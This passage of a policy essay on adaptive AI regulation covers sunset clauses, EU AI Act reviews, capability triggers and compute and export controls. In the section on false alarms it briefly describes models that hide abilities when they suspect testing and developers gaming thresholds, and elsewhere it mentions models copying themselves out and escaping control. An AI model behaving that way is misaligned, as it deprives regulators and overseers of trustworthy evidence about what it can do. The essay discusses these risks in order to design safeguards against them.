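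Frazier also recommends regular reviews for laws that don't expire, though his evidence is mixed. Nine US federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. By 2014, a study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or eliminated text 90% of the time. He takes this as a sign that statutes need reviews too. But text counted as "clarified" could have changed very little, and the difference between the two periods suggests that results depend heavily on whether an administration wants to change anything.

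### Europe's reviews and its moving deadlines

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has mandatory reviews but no general expiry date. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the schedule. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether to change the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must evaluate broader questions, such as whether the high-risk list needs whole new areas. It reports the results to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The Commission did not produce its first annual report until 2026.

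Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024. Most require someone to collect data on their effects, but only the Commission can start a revision of any of them. His main complaint about the AI Act is that Article 112(10) allows the Commission to propose amendments when technology changes but doesn't require it to. The text says "shall, if necessary", but the Commission decides what is necessary, so his point largely stands. Article 7(3) also lets the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list when they no longer pose a significant risk, although Schrepel says it can only add them.

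Schrepel proposes letting national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review once a measurement passes an agreed threshold. This would help if the Commission were reluctant to look at a problem, but Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on any amendment to the law.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that the obligations for high-risk uses such as those in employment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU delayed the obligations because technical standards, and the bodies that check products against them, weren't ready. The amendment also banned two more practices and gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers.

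In November 2025, the Commission had proposed something close to a sunrise clause, under which the obligations would have started a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The final law uses only the dates. This gives companies more certainty, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to pass another amendment. The 2026 amendment took effect six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time did so without knowing whether they needed to.

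The guide lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 112, so the Commission must still complete its first broad evaluation by 2 August 2028. The main high-risk obligations will have applied for only eight months by then, and the high-risk obligations for products will start that same day. The Commission will know a good deal about how companies prepared but very little about whether the rules prevented harm.

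The approaching deadline seems to have done more than the scheduled reviews to make the EU amend the Act. Even so, the amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, longer than a six-month takeoff.

### Sunsets in the five worlds

Sunset clauses work best if AI progress stalls. In the earlier example of a law against publishing model weights, engineers could show at the renewal vote that a compressed model below the threshold was just as capable as the large ones. Companies that benefited from the law would need a majority to keep it, and legislators would have time to correct any mistake they made.

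A slow and dispersed world is nearly as favourable, because there is time for several reviews and rival companies have reason to challenge one another's evidence. The main problem would be lawmakers' workload. Gersen cites a study finding that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992. If every AI law expired every two years, many would probably get only a hurried vote.

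In the fast worlds, the takeoff will probably fall between renewal votes. A six-month takeoff that starts at a random point in a two-year renewal cycle has a 25% chance of including a vote, compared with 12.5% for a four-year cycle and about 4% for a 12-year one. Even if legislators voted during the takeoff, much of their evidence would describe the previous year's AI.

A six-month term would guarantee a vote, but each vote is another chance for the law to lapse by accident. If each renewal had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one lapse in ten years would be 23% with a two-year term and 64% with a six-month term. In a fast and dispersed world, an accidental lapse could remove the rules in the middle of a crisis. Rules that tighten when a danger sign appears would suit that world better than any fixed schedule of renewals.

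If AI develops slowly and one company dominates, the effect of an expiry date depends on whom the rule restrains. An expiry date would be dangerous for a law that makes the company accept inspectors, because the company can end the law by persuading one committee chair to delay the renewal. It would be useful for a ban on open models, which protects the company from competitors, because the company would have to win a vote to renew the ban, while its opponents would only need to block it.

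In a future where change is fast and power is concentrated, even a required vote on renewing a law may do little to constrain those in power. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and the parliament they controlled renewed it.

### What should expire

Grants of power should usually expire, while limits on power should not. The US Constitution permanently bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so each grant of money expires but the limit remains. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton argued that this would make legislators regularly reconsider whether the country needed an army, and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. An AI law could similarly make any emergency power to seize data centres expire after 90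 days, with a new vote required for each extension. If the 90-day limit itself had an expiry date, a government that wanted to hold the power indefinitely could wait for the limit to lapse.

Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because no generation could bind the next. James Madison replied that nobody could say when one generation ended and the next began, and he feared factional fights as each expiry approached. His second objection is especially relevant to limits on power, since the strongest faction would know years in advance when the limits would end.

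Many AI laws are harder to classify. A right to inspect laboratories, for example, gives power to the government and also limits the power of companies. One solution is to make the right to inspect and the duty to report accidents permanent, and have the compute threshold and the detailed audit standard expire unless renewed. If the temporary rules lapsed, the regulator could still find out what companies were doing, and whoever blocked the renewal would gain less.

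Legislators can also make a renewal harder to block. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill that would have required regular reviews of federal agencies. If committees didn't act on the president's recommendations within a year, each house would automatically vote on them. A similar rule for AI laws would stop one committee chair from letting a law expire without a vote, though it wouldn't help if most legislators depended on the dominant company.

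## Can rules change automatically when conditions change?

Adaptive regulation changes a rule in response to events. The legislature decides in advance what officials will measure, which reading (the trigger) will change the rule, and what the new rule will be. A sunset clause, by contrast, makes legislators reconsider a law on a date they chose years earlier, whether or not anything has changed.

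Some motorways already change their speed limits automatically in fog. Sensors measure visibility, a controller compares the reading with a set minimum, and the signs show a lower limit when visibility falls below it. The road authority can check later whether fewer drivers crashed. Measuring, comparing, changing the requirement and checking the effect form a loop, and the rule stops adapting if any of the four steps is missing.

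We can judge how adaptive a law is by checking whether it requires anyone to collect data on its effects, how often that data arrives, and whether the law sets a figure that triggers a change. It also matters who can start the change and whether they can loosen the rule as well as tighten it. The Chips Act, one of the eight EU digital laws that Schrepel examined, lists precise indicators, but these only go into an annual report and don't trigger any change.

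Different organisations may also carry out different steps. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces how evidence moves under the EU AI Act. Developers produce it when they test their systems, national authorities and advisory bodies gather it, and the European Commission acts on it. The paper argues that the Act lacks a clear technical basis for passing this evidence upwards, and that standard test environments could supply one.

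A trigger can change a number or switch on a duty, but it can't redesign a law. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose, such as education or policing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a poem, a program or a diagnosis, so it had no single purpose to regulate. The European Parliament responded with separate rules for general-purpose models, which it could do only because the Act had not yet passed. Nobody could have written a trigger for this change in 2021 without foreseeing the problem of general-purpose models, which the drafters had missed.

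### Planning London's flood defences

Flood planners have a well-developed method for using triggers, which *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out in full. Planners first work out each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it will stop working. They then prepare other measures to switch to, and a sequence of these switches is called a pathway. They watch indicators called signposts, and the trigger is the signpost reading at which they must start switching to finish before the tipping point.

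The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, takes this approach in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan. London's main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river that opened in 1983. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the plan's thresholds. The walls upstream must be raised before the barrier averages more than 50 closures a year, because staff can't maintain it properly beyond that point. Higher walls will allow the gates to stay open for higher tides. The barrier must be improved or replaced before the water level there with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year passes 6.5 metres.

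The planners have prepared four options for that last step: making the existing barrier taller, adding areas to store floodwater, building a new barrier, or building one with locks so that boats can still pass when it closes more often. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* gives them until 2040 to choose and until 2070 to have the chosen option in place. It also calls for a plan by 2030 for securing the land. An option will be lost if developers build houses on its only suitable site in the meantime.

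The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its guide *Taking an adaptive approach*. In the first full update, it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream forward by 15 years, to 2050, because sea level rise was accelerating, as its 2023 press release *Thames Estuary 2100* announced. It also moved the choice of barrier forward from 2050 to 2040 and kept all the options open, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

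Those dates may already be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times quoted unnamed officials who said the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). A choice made in 2040 would then leave 10 to 20 years for building instead of 30. The gates have closed more often than their designers expected, which has worn them out faster and made repairs harder. According to the report, they may close 50 times a year by 2035. But the agency plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035, which should reduce closures.

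### How early should a trigger go off?

The Thames planners can wait five years between readings because the sea rises slowly, but AI triggers need a different margin. Suppose serious danger begins when AI systems can complete software tasks that would take an expert 160 hours, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every d months. If a government needs T months to respond, it must set the trigger at 160 ÷ 2^(T/d) hours.

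| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 12 months | Trigger if the response takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 57 hours | 147 hours |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 135 hours |
| 2 months | 2.5 hours | 113 hours |

A government that needs a year to respond has to guess the doubling time. If it chooses 57 hours and AI doubles every two months, it will have only three months to respond. If it chooses 2.5 hours and AI doubles every eight months, it will act three years too soon. A government that can respond faster depends less on the forecast. If it needs only a month, it could choose 113 hours and be in time at all three speeds, and it would never act more than about three months early.

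### A law with two triggers

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now that would take effect only if AI had certain consequences. He suggests that mounting job losses could trigger extra unemployment benefits or higher taxes on the rich, while job growth could trigger better sick leave and smaller corporate subsidies. Other duties could become stricter as models become more powerful. He thinks this would also help AI companies, because they would know in advance how their actions would change the law.

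A hypothetical law shows what legislators would have to decide. Its first part extends unemployment benefits by 26 weeks if the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work falls at least two percentage points below its 2026 average. Its second part applies when an AI model can complete half of a secret set of software tasks, each of which would take an expert about 110 hours. The developer must then admit resident inspectors and get approval before giving the model to more users.

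| Step | Fall in employment | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The statistics office averages three monthly surveys and publishes the result a month later (4 months) | A public institute tests each new model before wide use, including inside the company (2 weeks) |
| Certify | Three independent statisticians check the calculation (2 weeks) | A panel of outside engineers checks the test (1 week) |
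| Start the duty | Benefit offices begin paying (1 month) | Inspectors arrive (1 week) |
| Switch it off | Employment stays within one point of the 2026 average for six months | The regulator accepts evidence that the duty is unnecessary, or legislators don't renew it after three years |

The certifiers decide only whether the reading is correct. If they could also consider whether the duty was wise, they would be making an ordinary political decision, and lobbyists would lobby them as they do politicians. A developer could appeal, but the duty would apply during the appeal, because a lawsuit could last longer than the takeoff.

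The capability trigger takes four weeks, but the employment trigger takes about five and a half months after employment suddenly falls. In a six-month takeoff, people would receive their first payment two weeks before the takeoff ended. The government could use weekly benefit claims instead, which would be faster but cause more false alarms.

The two duties also need different ways to end. Employment can recover, so the measurement that starts the first duty can also end it. The duty starts when employment is two points below the average and ends when it recovers to one point below, because a single threshold could make the payments stop and start every few months. A model that can complete the tasks won't lose that ability, so the second duty can end only if better safeguards or more experience show that it isn't needed.

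The 2026 average is deliberately fixed, because a baseline that moved with permanent job losses would make them look normal over time. The United States had this problem with its extended unemployment benefits, which start automatically under a basic rule that compares a state's unemployment with its level over the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer unusual by that standard, and Congress had to let states use a three-year comparison to keep the benefits going.

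The employment trigger also ignores the cause of the fall. Between February and April 2020, the American employment rate for this age group fell by more than ten percentage points because of the pandemic. Extra benefits would have been a reasonable response, but a halt to AI research would not. Adding "caused by AI" to the trigger wouldn't solve this, because economists could argue about the cause for years. It is better to attach a duty that would make sense whatever the cause.

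### Triggers that already exist

AI companies have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under these if-then commitments, a company must strengthen its safeguards if a model passes a threshold, and it promises not to deploy the model without them. Skladany objects that these commitments don't bind every company, carry no penalties and leave private companies to decide how much safety is enough.

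Mengesha also points to a trigger that works in the other direction. Anthropic has said it can lower the required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The company has a reasonable argument for this. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one careful company may sacrifice its business without making anyone much safer.

A clause that releases a company from its safeguards when a rival goes ahead without them is riskier if every company has one. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards. If their promises are unconditional, on average 4.5 of them will keep their word. If each promise depends on the others, there is a 41% chance that at least one company will go ahead and release all the rest. A company that wants to relax its safeguards may also be the judge of whether its rival has passed the threshold.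 An outside body should make that judgement, and the clause should release a company only from safeguards that the rival's model has made pointless. Protecting its own model from theft, for example, might still be worthwhile.

State laws use simpler triggers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A company that grows past the revenue threshold becomes subject to these duties without another vote. Revenue is easy to audit, but it is a poor measure of danger because a small company could build a dangerous model before it had many customers.

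California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for its strictest duties and applies it to the previous calendar year. A company that passed the threshold in February might not have those duties until the following January. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the one based on training compute. This provision covers measuring and comparing, but the third step, changing the rule, still requires the legislature to act.

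The draft federal SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold during that delay. The delay would happen only once, which is a good reason to pass such a law before anyone needs it. Congress could also make the simplest duties, such as reporting accidents and admitting testers, start immediately.

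### Would a federal override stop states learning?

New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California generally allows 15 days. In principle, legislators could compare the two to see whether the shorter deadline produced useful early warnings or hurried, inaccurate reports. A federal law that overrode both would end the comparison.

It is less clear how much would be lost, because the same few companies operate in both New York and California. A company that has told New York about an accident within three days gains little by delaying its report to California. States would learn more from differences in what their regulators do with the reports, or from a duty that only one of them imposes. In the meantime, companies have to follow several sets of rules.

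Congress could keep most of the benefit by standardising the measurements and leaving the duties to the states. Every state would use the same definition of an incident and the same capability tests, but each could set its own trigger or impose stricter duties when a model met it. This would make comparisons easier. Congress would still need to set a federal minimum, because a dangerous model developed in a state with no rules could harm people in all the others.

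### A registry of plans

A trigger may go off correctly even though nobody has coordinated the response. Mengesha notes that company policies treat each hazard separately. They have no clear plan for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that copies itself out of the company but then fails to improve itself. In a crisis, the people who need to act together may be discussing how to do so for the first time.

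He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would then file standard if-then plans, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital planning to move its records to a cloud provider that intends to shut down in the same emergency.

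The idea draws on experiments about climate change. When players don't know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lies, they often stop contributing enough to avoid it because each expects the others to hold back, even though they would all be better off cooperating. Mengesha argues that AI companies face the same problem, and that seeing one another's plans would make cooperation easier even if they still disagreed about the threshold. But publishing every plan could help attackers, so the registry might show the full filings only to those who need them.

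Companies might also file impressive plans and ignore them. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or a better chance of government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger went off. The bond would have to be large. If withdrawing a model cost a company $50 million a day, a $1 billion bond would equal only 20 days of those losses, and a dominant company might treat it as a fee. Even then, the authority would know which promise the company had broken.

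### False alarms and hidden abilities

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, two of which are dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms will be false. If every alarm stopped a product launch, companies would soon persuade legislators to weaken the law.

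A second, independent test with the same accuracy would reduce false alarms. About 87% of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous, but requiring two failures would miss 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%. The law could therefore impose a light duty, such as admitting inspectors, after one failed test and stop the launch only after two.

Governments could learn how often automatic triggers misfire by first trying them on their own use of AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that certain incidents or new capabilities should automatically lead to tighter access to a system, independent review or suspension. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier intends the framework to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but hasn't tested it. A tax office could test it fairly safely,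 since suspending a chatbot by mistake would mean longer queues for a week.

Repeated testing is less useful if the model hides its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that suspect they are being tested. A model that hides an ability from one test will probably hide it from the next, so the errors are no longer independent. Regulators also need evidence from outside the tests, such as accident reports, records of how the company uses the model, and the share of the company's research that AI now does.

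A developer could also cheat by training a model to perform just below the threshold on the known tasks, or by dividing the work between two models that each stay below it. Keeping the tasks secret and changing them makes this harder, and inspectors could test the combined system that employees use.

Governments have their own reasons to influence the readings. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. That autumn, a government shutdown prevented the bureau from conducting its October household survey. A law that relied on one monthly figure from one office could fail if officials influenced the figure or if it was never collected. Legislators could require a second source, such as employers' tax records, and specify what happens when a reading is missing.

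If a capability test result is missing, it should count as a failure. This matters most if AI advances slowly and one company dominates, because the company could otherwise avoid inspection by withholding its model. Under this rule, withholding the model would bring inspectors sooner. If AI progress stalls, the trigger might never go off, and the testing institute would need regular drills to keep its staff and skills. If AI advances quickly and power is concentrated, the trigger could work perfectly and still achieve nothing, because the dominant actor could refuse to let the inspectors in.

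## Does controlling computing power work in every scenario?

Computing power is easier to monitor than a model's abilities, which the model may hide during testing, because a developer can't easily hide the building where it trains a model. The leading AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Only a few companies design the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government with influence over these few companies can therefore affect who builds advanced AI.

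Chips are also easier to control than algorithms or model weights because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. A country that can no longer get new chips can keep using the ones it has, but within a few years they will be far behind the newest.

### How the controls work

Reporting thresholds use training compute as a rough sign of danger. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A training run of that size would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a month, running at 40% of their maximum speed. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), in which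 a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Congress has not passed a federal threshold, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the one in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order.

Export controls restrict the chips themselves. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing slower chips for China, the A800 and H800. The US government banned those a year later and blocked their much weaker successor, the H20, in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. It reversed its decision on the H20 that summer.

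For several years a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close that gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year. Data centres that share work count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large order between buildings. Data centres already serving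 such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

This makes cloud companies check who ultimately owns each customer. That is easy with a well-known Chinese company and much harder with a new one registered in Singapore.

Smuggling is another way round the controls. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). For comparison, Epoch AI puts the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest AI data centres, at about 1.1 gigawatts.

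Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make exporters verify where their chips are. The strictest option is to ping the chip. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A smuggler can delay the signal but can't speed it up, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing would need about 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

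The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. The Commerce Department could also choose a weaker method, such as on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, so a smuggler who knew the audit date could borrow the missing chips or move illegal ones. In mid-November, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill.

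A ping shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. To tell whether the chip had taken part in a large training run, inspectors would need tamper-proof records of its work, kept by the chip or the data centre. Such records are harder to design than a ping, because inspectors must be able to confirm that the operator left nothing out, without learning its trade secrets.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

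Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 10²³ in a little over four years. A hundred H100s could then train it in a month, and a Chinese customer renting just below the new American limit could train it in about four days.

A common round estimate is that training efficiency improves threefold a year, but the best direct measurement is lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the best public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total improvement is 44-fold over six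 years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after four years | Time to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 8 × 10²³ | About 7 years |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 9-fold | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. Some innovations help large runs much more than small ones, so the true rate near the threshold may be well above 1.9. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. But the same effect should slow the fall in required compute later, because techniques that work best in huge runs will help less once the ability needs only a modest one. Two- to threefold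 a year seems a reasonable range for the period up to 2025.

The ninefold row is there because progress has probably sped up since. If efficiency improved at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic's progress as a whole, a threefold yearly gain would become a ninefold one. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any RL, also provides some evidence of a speedup. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's logarithmic measure of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

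That doesn't mean efficiency improved seven times as fast, since larger training runs also reduce loss. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Instead of AI speeding up its own development, the forum commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the pace may soon drop again. A legislature can't safely write any of these rates into a law meant to last ten years.

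A fixed threshold like the EU's will also cover more models that nobody meant to regulate, even as it misses more of the dangerous ones. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold.

### Compute spent after training

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (RL). Lawmakers can count RL toward a compute threshold, as California has. The compute used to run the finished model is harder to include, because nobody knows at the time of training how much people will use.

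Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If a million copies each produce three tokens a second for a year, they will use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as training did. The threshold doesn't count the computation used to run the model, even though the copies might do a great deal of scientific research or hacking.

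A model can also get better answers by using more compute on each problem. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. It couldn't separate the effects of the two, and one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026. Newer chips run models better than their raw speed suggests. If the gap persisted, a data centre that stayed at 12 million TPP could, by replacing its chips, run about 1.8 times as many agents each year as the year before. The American rental limit measures raw processing, so it would not account for this increase.

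However, all those agents still need chips. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. An actor that steals a model can copy it immediately but needs a large data centre to run a million copies. The shift to running models therefore weakens training thresholds but strengthens the case for tracking chips.

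### The controls in five worlds

The table tests a package of a fixed reporting threshold, export controls with customer checks, and location checks on chips.

| Test world | Does it do its job? | Does it do harm? | Can people change it? | Who holds the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | It has little to do | Paperwork, and lost sales for chipmakers | Yes | Chip-exporting governments, less and less |
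| Slow and dispersed | Well at first, then worse as algorithms improve and rivals make chips | It encourages rivals to build their own industries | Yes | Several governments |
| Slow and concentrated | It restrains everyone except the dominant actor | It protects that actor's lead | In law, but the dominant actor will resist | The dominant actor or its government |
| Fast and dispersed | The threshold fails, but chip records still help | Cutting off a rival could start a conflict | Only by executive order | Governments with large data centres |
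| Fast and concentrated | Only before one actor has won | It may help one actor win | No | The dominant actor |

In a fast takeoff, algorithms may improve enormously while the stock of chips barely changes. At the recent rate, quarterly chip sales would grow by about 60% in six months. If AI researchers made training 100 times as efficient over the same period, the 10²⁵ threshold would become nearly useless. But a list of the world's large data centres would still be mostly accurate, so governments that agreed on a pause would know which buildings to inspect.

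They would need to have made the list beforehand, because the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require location checks, which is longer than a six-month takeoff. The list would also have to cover ordinary cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, and someone could quickly repurpose the chips used elsewhere in an emergency.

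Executive rules can change faster than statutes. The November rule took effect the day the government published it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. That speed would be valuable in a fast and dispersed world. In a slow and concentrated one, it would also let an official friendly to a dominant company tighten the rules against its competitors before anyone could object.

The concentrated worlds pose another problem, because under a reporting duty, the regulator learns about a large model but the duty doesn't stop anyone from building it. The dominant company can file its report and keep building, while a competitor abroad may be unable to get the chips at all.

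### Export controls and the date of AGI

In his Forethought essay, Ord worries that export controls will have backfired by 2035, because China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. This applies only if transformative AI arrives late. He says the White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls, but was thinking about shorter timelines.

Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided to make its own chips long before 2022. Its government set targets for self-sufficiency in the *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015. Without the controls, they argue, China would have built its own industry while buying unlimited American chips. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which makes it harder for China to build that industry.

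The early figures support the defenders. Epoch AI estimates that in the second quarter of 2024, Huawei produced AI chips with the computing power of about 45,000 H100s, while Nvidia produced the equivalent of about 680,000. But Ord is worried about 2035, and an industry can grow a great deal in eleven years. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI. That gap could be decisive in a fast takeoff, but wouldn't matter much if AI progress stalled.

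Suppose the controls bring a benefit B if transformative AI arrives before 2035 and cause a loss L if it arrives later. They are worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, where p is the probability of arrival before 2035. In Ord's forecast, p is roughly 40%, so the benefit would have to be more than one and a half times the loss. In Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which is for a somewhat different milestone, p is about 70%, so the controls would be worthwhile even if the loss were twice the benefit.

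The defenders don't have to accept that L is large, since they think China would have caught up anyway. So they disagree with Ord about what the controls change as well as about dates. Controls on chipmaking machines look safer than controls on chips, because a ban on chips creates customers for Chinese factories, while a ban on machines mainly makes those factories harder to equip. But a ban on machines also gives China a reason to develop its own machines.

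### When the lever serves the powerful

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company that wants to build a data centre in São Paulo may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city gets its chips at once. The exemption makes sense as a measure against smuggling, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries.

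Controls on computing power serve the powerful when the people who decide who gets chips also gain by refusing them. How much damage they can do depends on the type of control. A register lets a government find out where chips are. A licensing system also lets it refuse new ones, and a remote off switch would let it disable chips that other countries have already bought and use to run their hospitals. Pinging chips requires much of the same machinery as an off switch, including secret keys in each chip and a server that the chip must answer. A country that accepts pings should insist on independent proof that its chips will keep working if the pings stop.

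Some governments may still want a switch that disables chips, to stop AI systems that have escaped human control. They could divide the keys so that no country could use it alone, but this would slow the response in an emergency. In the fast and concentrated world, the dominant actor might hold all the keys. It is safer to make the register permanent and let the power to refuse or disable chips expire unless legislators renew it.

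### Rules that age better

Lawmakers can change a computing-power threshold over time, but they first have to decide what it is for. It must fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, but rise as the largest models grow if it is meant to cover only those few. Because these goals require opposite changes, a single threshold will soon fail at both.

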